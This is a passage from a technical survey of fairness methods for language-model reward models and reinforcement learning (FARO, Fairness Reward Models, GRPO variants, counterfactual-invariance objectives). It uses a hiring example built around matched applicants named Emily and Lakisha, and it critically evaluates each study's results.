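The constraint has three versions, all based on p = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice.

| Constraint | What must be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average p |
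| Equalized odds | The average p, separately for comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly and incorrectly |
| Counterfactual fairness | The average p among cases that share a permitted attribute, such as age |

These definitions differ from the usual ones. Equalized odds normally groups people by a true outcome, such as whether they repaid a loan, and requires equal error rates within each outcome. Counterfactual fairness normally requires that a person's prediction would stay the same if they belonged to another group, which a matched pair approximates. FARO's version of counterfactual fairness compares averages over different people who share a trait such as age.

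The demographic parity constraint has a more serious problem in hiring, because it equalizes agreement with the annotators, not the treatment of applicants. Suppose the annotators choose "Yes" for Emily and "No" for Lakisha, and the reward model gives each of those choices a probability of 0.9. The average p is 0.9 for both groups, so the model meets demographic parity exactly while reproducing the discrimination. A developer could avoid this by defining q_i as the average probability that "Yes" beats "No", which would make equal selection rates the target.

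FARO gives each constraint a penalty weight and adds the weighted violations to the loss. It trains the reward model with the weights fixed, then raises the weight of each violated constraint, lowers the others, and repeats. The constraints use the probability p because a simple count of correct rankings would have no useful gradient. FARO compares every other group with one reference group, so nine groups need eight comparisons rather than 36. If two groups are each within 0.02 of the reference group, they are within 0.04 of each other.

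Choi and colleagues prove that the remaining violation shrinks with more rounds of training and more data from the smallest group. But the proof assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, so the result isn't strictly guaranteed for a language model.

### From a fair reward to a fair policy

FARO's theory also covers the policy. Let Δ be the largest disparity between groups, and let KL measure how far the trained policy has moved from the reference model. Then

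Δ(policy) ≤ Δ(reference model) + √(2·KL)

If the reference model has a disparity of 0.10 and KL is 0.02, the trained policy's disparity can't exceed 0.30. When KL reaches 0.5, the last term equals 1 and the bound no longer excludes any disparity. A larger β keeps KL small, which limits how much unfairness training can add. The bound doesn't depend on whether the reward is fair, so the same limit applies to a biased reward.

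According to a separate theorem, a policy trained on a FARO reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an unconstrained reward, apart from a small error term. The proof assumes that a smaller disparity in the reward always produces a smaller disparity in the policy, but the gap formula above gives a counterexample (derived here, not a published objection). Suppose the reference model's P(Yes) is 0.60 for Emily and 0.50 for Lakisha. A reward with D = 0 for both is fair but leaves the ten-point gap. An unconstrained reward with D = 0.04 for Lakisha and zero for Emily is less fair, but with β = 0.1 it raises Lakisha's P(Yes) to about 0.60 and closes the gap. For matched pairs, the theorem would hold if the reference model already treated the two arms equally.

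Choi and colleagues also describe a version of FARO for DPO. It calculates p from the policy's log ratios to the reference model, so it constrains how much training changes each group's answers. A gap between groups in the reference model can therefore remain after this training too.

### FARO's experiments and its need for group labels

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset grouped by sociodemographic attributes, starting from three small instruction-tuned models. They then used the reward models to choose answers on BBQ. The table covers BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Each cell gives the bias score, where zero means no bias, followed by accuracy in parentheses.

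| Model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 (63.9%) | 6.81 (63.2%) | 12.96 (63.7%) | 10.55 (62.9%) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 (42.1%) | 9.15 (46.6%) | 10.86 (44.0%) | 9.01 (45.9%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 (59.0%) | 9.11 (59.2%) | 10.87 (57.7%) | 8.04 (58.9%) |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy never dropped by more than about 1.3 points. On questions that did contain the answer, accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points. The bias scores on those questions were already small, and they moved slightly further from zero in Gemma and Qwen and closer to zero in Phi.

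The comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement could come from ordinary preference training. Gemma's improvement is the largest but also the least certain, because the researchers took its original BBQ scores from published results and measured the other two models' original scores themselves.

In a second experiment, the reward model picked the best of ten responses to prompts that mentioned a demographic group. This cut toxicity by 54% to 81% in Gemma, but by less than 10% in the other two models. Another test used US census data about employment, which is closer to a decision about people. FARO reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.007, from 0.037 with a standard classifier. FARO's accuracy was 0.889, compared with 0.877 for the standard classifier, a difference within the margin of error. None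 of these experiments used the fair reward to train a policy by reinforcement learning, so they don't test the claim that fairness transfers to the policy.

FARO also requires a group label for each training example. Choi and colleagues suggest getting these labels from annotations, a classifier, or a language model that infers the group from the prompt. Identifying the group is easy when a prompt contains "a Black applicant", but much harder when the cue is implicit, such as one of the ambiguous names in DiscrimEval.

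Mistakes in these labels make a reward model look fairer than it is. With two groups of equal size, if the classifier assigns 30% of each to the wrong group at random, the measured gap is only 40% of the real gap, so a limit of 0.02 on the measured gap would permit a real gap of 0.05. Real errors probably aren't random, since the classifier will miss the people whose names or hobbies are least typical of their group. Giving the reward model the inferred group as an input, which FARO allows, also turns an implicit cue into a stated attribute, and models often treat the two differently. Matched pairs avoid the labeling problem because the developer chose the cue and knows which version contains it.

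### Weighting answers by the fairness of their reasoning

A reward model can also affect decisions without changing the language model's weights. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) have a language model answer the same question many times, writing out its reasoning each time. Their Fairness Reward Model scores each chain of reasoning, and the final decision is a vote in which chains scored as fairer count for more.

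To build the training data, Hall and colleagues took 4,395 BBQ questions and had four Llama models write between 32 and 256 chains for each. GPT-4o-mini then labeled 255,000 individual steps as biased or unbiased, and found bias in about 21% of them. The researchers trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to predict these labels, using the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier:

L = −Σ [ y log σ(f(z)) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(f(z))) ]

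Here z is a reasoning step, f(z) is its score, and y is 1 for an unbiased step and 0 for a biased one. Each step has its own label rather than being compared with another response, so adding a constant to every score for one question would increase the loss. The scores therefore share a scale across questions, unlike Bradley-Terry rewards.

The labels are questionable. Three of the researchers each checked 100 steps, and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs about 75% of the time, while their own labels matched one another's 88% of the time. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but most steps are unbiased, so two labelers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, averaged only 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and the researchers, compared with 0.61 among the researchers.

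For a new decision, the language model writes 32 chains. A chain's score is the average of σ(f(z)) over its steps, and its weight in the vote is proportional to exp(score/T). The chains vote nearly equally when the temperature T is high, and lowering T makes fairness matter more, until the highest-scoring chains have most of the weight.

In one example, a chain that cited a defendant's race as a risk factor scored 0.699, and one that treated race as neutral scored 0.931. With T = 0.2, the neutral chain has 3.2 times the weight of the biased one. If 20 chains like the biased one gave "high risk" and 12 like the neutral one gave "low risk", the weighted vote would be "low risk", even though more chains gave "high risk".

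### Results on unseen decisions

Hall and colleagues trained the Fairness Reward Model only on BBQ reasoning and then applied it to three other tasks, with Llama 3.2 3B making the decisions. They measured gaps in true positive rates, and also in false positive rates for tasks with only two answers.

| Task | Groups compared | Gap between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: predict whether a defendant will reoffend | Black and White defendants | False positive gap fell by 25–75% | No significant loss |
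| Civil Comments: decide whether to remove a post | Religions or sexual orientations mentioned | Fell by up to 40% | Rose by about 4 points |
| Bias in Bios: identify a person's occupation | Men and women | Fell by more than 20% | No significant loss |

The reductions were statistically significant compared with both a single chain and a simple majority vote of 32. Telling the model to be fair also narrowed some gaps, but accuracy fell substantially. The remaining gaps could still be large. For religion in Civil Comments, the true and false positive gaps originally totaled more than 60 points, so even a 40% reduction would leave more than 36 points.

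The method also worked on Mistral 7B, which supplied none of the training chains. It reduced the gender gap in Bias in Bios by about a third. On COMPAS, the combined gap was smaller than with a majority vote, but the gap in true positive rates was larger. Labeling individual steps appears to matter. A version trained on one GPT-4o-mini label per chain did about as well on COMPAS, but its gap on Civil Comments was more than 10 points larger.

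This is impressive transfer for a small model trained on question answering, but it is weaker evidence about implicit bias because the COMPAS prompts state the defendant's race and the Civil Comments posts name the groups. Bias in Bios comes closest to testing implicit cues, since a biography can reveal gender through its wording, but guessing someone's occupation isn't the same as deciding whether to hire them.

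The Fairness Reward Model mainly detects explicit references to groups, sometimes too readily. One COMPAS chain that mentioned a racial statistic but based its decision on other evidence scored slightly lower than a chain that used race in its conclusion (0.744 against 0.745). Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the model is less likely to detect bias that is visible only in statistical patterns, which is the usual form of bias in a matched pair. If a language model listed more weaknesses in Lakisha's application than in Emily's, much as Nam and Demszky's models did with inexperienced teachers, each step could look unbiased on its own, and two rejections or two acceptances would get similar fairness scores.

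Reweighting also can't produce an answer that none of the chains reached. If all 32 chains end in a rejection for Lakisha, every weighted vote will too. To make acceptance more likely, a developer has to train the policy itself, as *BiasGRPO* does with a learned reward model for bias.

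## Reinforcement learning with fairness rewards

Reinforcement learning can make a policy that rarely accepts an applicant named Lakisha accept her more often. But it will make the policy treat her and an applicant named Emily equally only if the reward depends on how the policy treats both of them, and in GRPO the reward normally doesn't.

### One GRPO update

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

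Suppose Emily asks for feedback on her job application. The policy writes three replies, and the reward model scores them 4, 6 and 8. The advantage of each reply is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ. Computing it with a divisor of one less than the number of replies would give advantages of −1, 0 and +1.

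All the tokens in a reply (words or parts of words) share its advantage. In the standard form, which *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) sets out, the update raises the average over all tokens of

min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here w is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the reply, and the clip function keeps that ratio within ε of 1. With ε = 0.2 and a starting probability of 0.50, the objective rewards raising the probability of a token in the 8-point reply only up to 0.60, and lowering that of a token in the 4-point reply only down to 0.40. The 6-point reply has no effect. GRPO also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

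Now suppose Lakisha sends the same request, and the replies she gets score 3, 5 and 4. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are −1.22, +1.22 and 0. These are the same three advantages as for Emily, even though Lakisha's replies scored two points lower on average. The update doesn't reflect that gap because each reply is scored relative only to the other replies in its group.

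Another problem for hiring decisions is that GRPO's formula makes it slowest to help the applicants whom the model rejects most consistently. Suppose that accepting a qualified applicant earns 1 and rejecting one earns 0. With many sampled answers, and ignoring the clip and the penalty, GRPO raises the log-odds of "Yes" on average in proportion to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the current P(Yes). At 0.60 for Emily and 0.50 for Lakisha, the values are 0.49 and 0.50, so both applicants' log-odds rise at nearly the same rate. If Lakisha's P(Yes) were only 0.05, her value would be 0.22, and a group of 16 answers would contain no "Yes" at all 44% of the time.

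### Rewards from a hiring recommender

A reward can take several people into account if it is calculated from a whole list of candidates. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this in *Foundation Models at Work* with a method called AutoRefine. Their model rewrites job advertisements rather than judging applicants, and its reward depends on which candidates a recommender then matches to the new text.

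The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 to write job descriptions. They then trained a second component to estimate how much each possible next word would contribute to the reward, and used its estimates to adjust GPT-2's word probabilities. They used implicit language Q-learning rather than GRPO. This algorithm learns from stored text and its scores, which avoids a slow search of as many as a million profiles for every new advertisement.

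The recommender converts each advertisement and profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the profiles whose numbers are closest to the advertisement's. The reward measures how far the gender and location mix of those candidates is from a target mix. On the hiring platform, the target was the mix in the whole candidate pool. AutoRefine therefore uses a version of the equal-selection-rates target and does not test whether identical candidates get the same result.

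The table gives the scores for the original and rewritten advertisements. Diversity scores closer to zero are better. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, averaged over advertisements.

| Candidates | Diversity score | Women's impact ratio | Men's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News, a technology forum | −23.48 to −20.17 | 0.84 to 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.78 |
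| Bias in Bios | −6.14 to −5.93 | 0.70 to 0.55 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Workable, a hiring platform | −20.96 to −22.67 | 0.62 to 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.59 |

The main result is the 14% improvement on Hacker News. But those profiles didn't include gender, so the researchers assigned it at random, which means it can't have had any real connection with the wording of an advertisement. GPT-2 without AutoRefine already improved the score by 7%, to −21.75. The 14% also comes from the best of seven settings for how strongly the reward estimates alter the wording, and five of the other six did worse than GPT-2 alone.

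Results with recorded or predicted genders were mixed. On Bias in Bios, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates shrank in four of five occupations, but women's impact ratio fell sharply. On the hiring platform, men and women began almost level, and the rewrites put women ahead by about 0.08. Korkmaz and colleagues count the increase for women as an improvement (p = 0.069), but it looks more like overcorrection. The overall diversity score also got worse. Some rewrites introduced errors, such as changing "Princeton" to "Paris" and "NVIDIA" to "MIT".

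AutoRefine shows that a fairness reward can come from measured outcomes instead of human ratings. For a model that screens applicants, the equivalent would be a reward based on the whole shortlist.

### A reward for less biased language

*BiasGRPO*, by Reddy, Yang and Zhai, still compares responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, but changes the reward model. The researchers collected 2,930 sentences from three bias benchmarks and arranged them in 9,000 sets of four. Three commercial language models took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in each set. The researchers converted these choices into a score between 0 and 1 for every sentence, then trained a reward model with 0.1 billion parameters to predict it. "The chess player is known for his strategic gameplay" scored 0.96, while a sentence calling Arab people violent scored 0.

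They trained Phi-2, the small model used in Allam's BiasDPO study, on 20,999 prompts. About 10,000 came from an extended version of Allam's dataset, which covered 11 domains, including age, disability, nationality and combinations such as race and gender. Another 10,000 were the opening words of online comments, and 999 were questions that invite a stereotyped guess. For GRPO, they sampled four completions per prompt. For the comparison with DPO, they used IPO, the variant Allam preferred.

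| Test | Original Phi-2 | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

Reddy and colleagues argue that GRPO suits bias reduction because it doesn't require a perfect answer. If all four completions are biased, the least biased still gets a positive advantage. Their tests of group size support this. With two completions per prompt, toxicity on BOLD fell only to 0.024, and with eight it fell to 0.012. A version of DPO that also learned from the model's fresh answers barely improved on the original Phi-2, so sampling fresh answers doesn't by itself explain GRPO's gain.

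The evidence for reduced toxicity is fairly strong, but the BBQ results are much weaker. GRPO's accuracy of 31.2% is still below the roughly 33% expected from guessing, since BBQ questions have three options. Using eight completions raised accuracy to 37.8%. Some of the reward model's training sentences also came from BBQ, which gave GRPO and PPO an advantage over DPO on this test. In a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO again reduced toxicity the most, but its BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, the largest drop of the three methods. The researchers suggest that the training set had too few questions like those in BBQ.

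None of the tests involved a decision about a person. Like Allam's preference pairs, this reward wouldn't penalize an unfair "No" that contains no biased language. The trained policy also sometimes didn't follow the requested format. For example, it wrote "the activist" when told to fill a blank with "he" or "she". Reddy and colleagues consider this desirable, but an employer's software that expects a Yes or No could not use an answer in another format.

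### More weight for disadvantaged groups

A developer can also leave the reward alone and change how much each group's prompts count. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, did this for models that diagnose illness from medical images. Their method, also known as FairGRPO, uses an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. After calculating the usual advantages, it divides them by

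√(number of cases in the group) × the group's average reward

The method applies a similar factor to each kind of medical data, then rescales the whole batch. Small groups and groups with low accuracy therefore have more influence on training. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another and their average rewards are equal, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from about 1% to 9%.

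When patients' demographics are missing, EQPO groups cases by their rewards. For example, five answers to one X-ray might score 0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, and a clustering algorithm would group that case with others with a similar pattern. On an 8-billion-parameter medical model, EQPO reduced the largest F1 gap between groups by 42.7% compared with plain GRPO, from about 0.092 to 0.053.

This design differs from the others, but it aims for equal accuracy across different patients. It would have a modest effect on matched hiring pairs, where both groups would have the same number of cases. If "Yes" were correct and P(Yes) were 0.60 for Emily's group and 0.50 for Lakisha's, the advantages for Lakisha's group would count 1.2 times as much. The weights also can't help when every sampled answer fails, because the advantages are then zero and remain zero under any weight. Dai and colleagues criticize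 this weakness of GRPO.

### Training on pairs of prompts

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, published by Demir, Shen and colleagues in October 2026 from work at Meta, comes closest to rewarding equal treatment in matched pairs. It uses stated attributes and free-text answers. The researchers took prompts from four public datasets and had a language model write versions that differed only in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). This produced 2,582 pairs, 1,636 for race and 946 for gender. Another language model then labeled each pair under a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

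| Label | Pairs | What the answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same content in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or White user |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

These labels address the problem that Wang, Phan and colleagues raised, because a developer can use them to require equal answers only for the invariant pairs. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels contain debatable value judgments.

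They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 conversations that didn't mention people, then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, with 16 answers per prompt and Skywork as the reward model. The penalty for diverging from the reference model was very small (β = 0.001), so it did little to keep the policy close to its starting behavior.

Skywork's scores for identical answers averaged 0.243 points higher with the White prompt than with the Black one, and 0.236 points higher with the male prompt than with the female one.

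This difference depended on which prompt the policy had been answering. GRPO would cancel it if it were the same for every answer, as it cancels the two-point difference between Emily's and Lakisha's replies. The White prompt added 0.331 points for answers to White prompts and 0.153 for answers to Black prompts. The figures for gender were 0.379 and 0.088. Half the gap between each pair of figures is an own-prompt bonus, which an answer gains under the prompt it was written for. This bonus was about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender.

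Demir and colleagues conclude that GRPO rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the group. This is true only if more heavily tailored answers receive larger bonuses, because a bonus that every answer in a group received equally would cancel out. The averages alone don't prove that, but the team's measurements after training, described below, make the conclusion more convincing.

### Matching words and averaging rewards

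The researchers tested four objectives that connect the two arms. One of them, Response Matching, penalizes the policy when its next-token probabilities differ between the two prompts. The penalty is 0.1 times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the answer.

In a Yes/No decision, this directly penalizes the gap, but only slightly. With P(Yes) at 0.60 for Emily and 0.50 for Lakisha, the divergence is about 0.005, so the penalty is 0.0005. In a long answer, the penalty is an average over every token, so one unfair recommendation could have little effect on it. The penalty also discourages harmless differences such as "he" and "she".

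Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average. A fixed rule swaps the answer's demographic words before it is scored under the other prompt. For example, "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call tomorrow" becomes the same advice for a male patient. An answer that scores well only under its own prompt therefore gets a lower reward. But the average doesn't penalize the difference between the two scores, so an answer that scores 10 and 2, for an average of 6, beats one that scores 5 under both.

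The swap rule covers the words "black" and "white", gendered nouns and pronouns, and the titles Mr. and Ms. It leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" alone, but it can't change names or other implicit cues. A reply to Lakisha that uses her name will still say "Lakisha" when Skywork scores it under Emily's prompt. The researchers considered using a language model for the swaps, but it would have to process every sampled answer and could introduce biases of its own. A bare "Yes" or "No" needs no swap. For longer answers, developers who build their own matched pairs could add the names they used to the rule, but dialect would be much harder to handle.

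### Matching average rewards

Reward Expectation Matching tries to make the average reward equal in both arms. If μ is the average for one prompt and μ′ the average for the other, it minimizes ½(μ − μ′)². GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so the researchers convert this into a correction. In the arm with rewards r, each answer's training reward becomes

standardized reward − α(r̄₋ᵢ − r̄′)(rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ)

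Here r̄₋ᵢ is the average of the other answers in the same arm, r̄′ is the average of the opposite arm, and α controls the strength of the correction. Leaving an answer out of its own arm's average avoids the bias in the update that would arise if the answer affected both the estimated gap and its own weight. The formula for the other arm has the same form.

The earlier replies had rewards of 4, 6 and 8 for Emily and 3, 5 and 4 for Lakisha. With α = 0.1, consider Emily's 8-point reply first. Her other two replies average 5, which is 1 above Lakisha's average of 4. The 8-point reply is 3 above the average of the other two, so it loses 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3. For Lakisha's 5-point reply, the other two average 3.5, which is 2.5 below Emily's average of 6. The 5-point reply is 1.5 above the average of the other two, so it gains 0.1 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 0.375.

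| Applicant | Reward | Standardized reward | Correction | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 4 | −1.22 | +0.90 | −0.32 |
| Emily | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emily | 8 | +1.22 | −0.30 | +0.92 |
| Lakisha | 3 | −1.22 | −0.225 | −1.45 |
| Lakisha | 5 | +1.22 | +0.375 | +1.60 |
| Lakisha | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training still favors the best reply in each arm, but it pushes harder to improve Lakisha's replies and less hard to improve Emily's, so part of the gap closes because Emily's replies improve more slowly. In this small artificial example, an α just above 0.2 would make Emily's worst reply more valuable than her best, which illustrates why α has to stay low.

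The correction also assumes that rewards for different prompts share a scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee. In the earlier hiring example, "Yes" and "No" scored 4.5 and 3.5 for Emily but 1.5 and 0.5 for Lakisha. With P(Yes) at 0.60 for Emily and 0.50 for Lakisha, the average rewards are 4.1 and 1.0. The correction narrows this gap by pushing the policy to reject Emily and accept Lakisha. Even if the policy did so every time, the averages would still differ, at 3.5 and 1.5, so an arbitrary difference in scale would produce extreme overcorrection.

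### Comparing the arms under one prompt

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It swaps the demographic words in the answers to the male prompt, scores the results under the female prompt, and compares their average reward with that of the policy's own answers to the female prompt. It then does the reverse under the male prompt. Any fixed amount the reward model adds to every answer under one prompt shifts both averages equally, so it cancels when they are compared.

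In the hiring example, Emily's answers score 4.1 on average under her own prompt, and Lakisha's would score 4.0. Under Lakisha's prompt, Lakisha's answers score 1.0 on average, and Emily's would score 1.1. Both differences are 0.1 in size and reach zero only when P(Yes) is the same for the two applicants. This calculation applies the study's objective to a case outside its training data, and it works as long as the reward model scores "Yes" and "No" differently.

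When the model answers only Yes or No, a developer with access to the probabilities could add the squared log-odds gap directly to the training loss, without a reward model or sampled answers. The transformed objective is more useful when the policy explains its reasoning before deciding, or when the answer is a paragraph of advice.

### What happened to the rewards

Demir and colleagues tracked general quality with Skywork's scores on 725 held-out prompts that didn't mention demographics. All four objectives produced scores similar to plain GRPO's, so connecting the arms did little harm to quality by this measure. However, Skywork also supplied the training reward, so the result shows that the policies still learned to score well on Skywork. Scores from a different judge might have shown a loss of quality.

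The researchers tried α values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the transformed objective, and 0.2 reduced the Skywork reward. They used 0.1 for both versions of Reward Expectation Matching.

They also tested whether the policy had learned to tailor its answers to each group. Under each group's prompt, they compared the average rewards of answers written for that group and of the other group's answers after the word swap. The two averages were nearly equal before reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO increased the difference between them, because the policy learned to write answers that Skywork scored highly only under the prompt naming the group they were written for. This is the best evidence that the own-prompt bonus affects training, since a constant preference for one prompt would have canceled out in this comparison.

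For every group, the separation was smaller under all four objectives than under plain GRPO. It was smallest under Reward Symmetrization and the transformed objective, which score answers under both prompts. With the transformed objective, it was between 0.41 and 0.97 points. That objective trains the policy to reduce this difference, so the low values mainly show that the training worked and don't establish that decisions became fairer. On a separate test of Yes/No decisions, the gap grew under all four objectives.

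## Transfer to other decisions and answer formats

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, the Yes/No gap grew on decisions about whether to approve mortgages or grant parole. The policies had been trained on a different task, writing advice.

The way a model is used can change in three ways after training reduces its bias. Suppose a developer closes the gap between applicants named Emily and Lakisha in Yes/No interview decisions. Using the model for loan applications changes the domain. Asking it to rank five candidates, or to write feedback on one, changes the format. Adding a description of the employer, documents from a database or notes from earlier conversations changes the context. If a test changes two of these at once and the fix fails, the developer can't tell which change was responsible.

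### From written advice to Yes/No decisions

Demir and colleagues changed both the domain and the answer format in their test. They used DiscrimEval's 70 scenarios, fixed the person's age at 30, and compared Black with White people and women with men. They evaluated one version that states the person's group and another that suggests it with names, but their figures show only the first version, so the results below don't cover implicit cues.

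The starting model, which had only supervised training on conversations that didn't mention people, treated the groups nearly alike but gave unhelpful answers. The log-odds gap grew in all five reinforcement learning runs, most under plain GRPO and more slowly under the four objectives that connect the arms. None of the four brought the gap back to its starting level, and under Reward Expectation Matching it ended far above that level. Doubling the strength of the correction in the transformed objective narrowed the gap further, but it worsened answers to open-ended prompts and lowered accuracy on questions that require equal treatment.

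Some of this growth may occur because training made the model's choices less random. Wang's hiring study showed that such training enlarges the effect of every factor, relevant or not. If reinforcement learning doubled both the gap between groups and the gap between strong and weak applications, group would matter no more relative to merit than before. Dividing the group gap by the spread of the log-odds across scenarios would help to distinguish this general increase from a greater reliance on group.

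In a second experiment, the researchers mixed the invariant pairs with prompts where the group matters and prompts without people, and applied the fairness objectives only to the invariant pairs. This is closer to how a developer would train a general assistant. The DiscrimEval gap grew again, and this time it ended as large with the fairness objectives as with plain GRPO. The model trained with the transformed objective also answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer was to treat two groups differently, although its written answers to such prompts stayed about as good as the starting model's.

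On BBQ, every run trained only on invariant pairs, including plain GRPO, was more accurate than the starting model on questions that contained the answer and less biased on ambiguous ones. This held for both names and stated groups. A developer who checked only BBQ would conclude that plain GRPO had reduced bias, but it increased bias on DiscrimEval.

### Why matching words fails in long answers

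Three language models scored the answers to open-ended prompts on four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same for the other group, whether it assumed equal ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unrequested comments about the group. Plain GRPO scored lowest on all four, and the transformed objective scored highest overall. Response Matching, which penalizes differences in next-token probabilities, did well on forced-choice tests but much worse on the open-ended prompts.

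In one example from a Response Matching run, about a long-term savings goal, the model advised a White user to pay off high-interest debt and consult a financial advisor. It told a Black user to look for workshops and loan assistance from Black-led institutions and churches, and did not mention paying off high-interest debt. The judges gave the lower-scoring of the two answers an average of 58 out of 100. Yet the average divergence between the two prompts' word probabilities was only about 0.005, roughly what a single Yes/No decision would produce if the probability of Yes were 0.60 for one prompt and 0.50 for the other.

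The penalty misses this because it compares the two prompts after the same preceding words. Suppose that at each of 400 words, the prompt from the Black user adds a 0.5% chance of a phrase such as "Black-owned". The chance of at least one such phrase is then about 87%. Once it appears, the rest of the answer builds on it, and the model would continue similarly under either prompt, so the later text adds little to the penalty. A Yes/No answer has only one word where the prompts can diverge. The numbers here are illustrative, but the pattern fits the researchers' observation that the paired answers begin alike and drift apart.

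Each judge saw only one answer and had to predict how it would score the same answer for the other group. It could detect a stereotype, but it could easily miss that Lakisha's advice was shorter or less ambitious than Emily's. On invariant pairs, all three judges gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were near the maximum, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.26 for invariant pairs and 0.39 for pairs where the group matters. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors in the scores but doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

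### Short tests and realistic use

Other evidence suggests that short tests are a poor way to choose a model for longer tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three writing tasks. The short tests included completing "accountant is" and deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The writing tasks were bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a given job, profiles of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English.

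Across seven instruction-tuned models, the least biased model on the short tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance. Bias scores on the different writing tasks were also largely uncorrelated, so answer length isn't the only obstacle to transfer, and a fix that works for stories may not work for user profiles. With only seven models, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

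*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The researchers tested four models on sentences like those in the pronoun test, first by comparing the probabilities of two possible continuations and then by asking multiple-choice questions. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male. Within each model, the results from the two formats had a correlation of at least 0.94.

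Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within a model, and a model that links nursing with women in one format will probably do so in another. Lum and colleagues compared whole models, which may share that pattern but differ in its strength. Sivakumar and colleagues also kept the same sentences and a fixed set of answers, while Lum and colleagues moved to free text. A high correlation also doesn't mean the bias stays the same size. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference was 22 percentage points with the first format and 10 with direct questions, though the pattern across occupations barely changed.

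Switching from Yes/No questions to a ranking can bring back a large difference in outcomes even if training transferred perfectly. Suppose training on matched pairs reduces the log-odds gap on Yes/No questions from 0.405 to 0.02. Near 50%, the remaining gap changes the probability of a Yes by half a percentage point. But if an employer asks for the single best candidate and the model always picks the one with the higher score, the same gap could put the favored candidate first in every matched pair.

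Rewording a question is a smaller change than switching to a ranking, but it can still change a model's answer. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, asked models questions such as whether men or women are lazier, then reworded the questions in six ways. GPT-4o-mini declined to choose until the researchers added a sentence about how both groups are portrayed, then chose men. Fine-tuning on original and reworded questions raised the share of safe responses from 54.7% to over 88.9%. But these questions ask openly about groups, so a model can pass by refusing to choose, which doesn't help an employer who has to decide whether to interview someone.

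### New domains, including lending and recommendation

An early test changed little besides the domain. In *Do the Right Thing, Just Debias! Multi-Category Bias Mitigation Using LLMs*, Roy, Khanna and colleagues (2024) trained FLAN-T5, a small model, to rewrite biased sentences. The two datasets were ANUBIS, which contained 1,507 stereotyped sentences with neutral versions, and WIKIBIAS, which contained edits from Wikipedia. After supervised fine-tuning, some models also received PPO or DPO training. The PPO reward was 1 if a classifier labelled the rewrite unbiased and 0 otherwise. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the wording of a reference rewrite from 0 to 100.

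| Training data | Test data | Supervised only | With PPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANUBIS | ANUBIS | 3.27 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| ANUBIS | WIKIBIAS | 60.73 | 69.45 | 42.83 |
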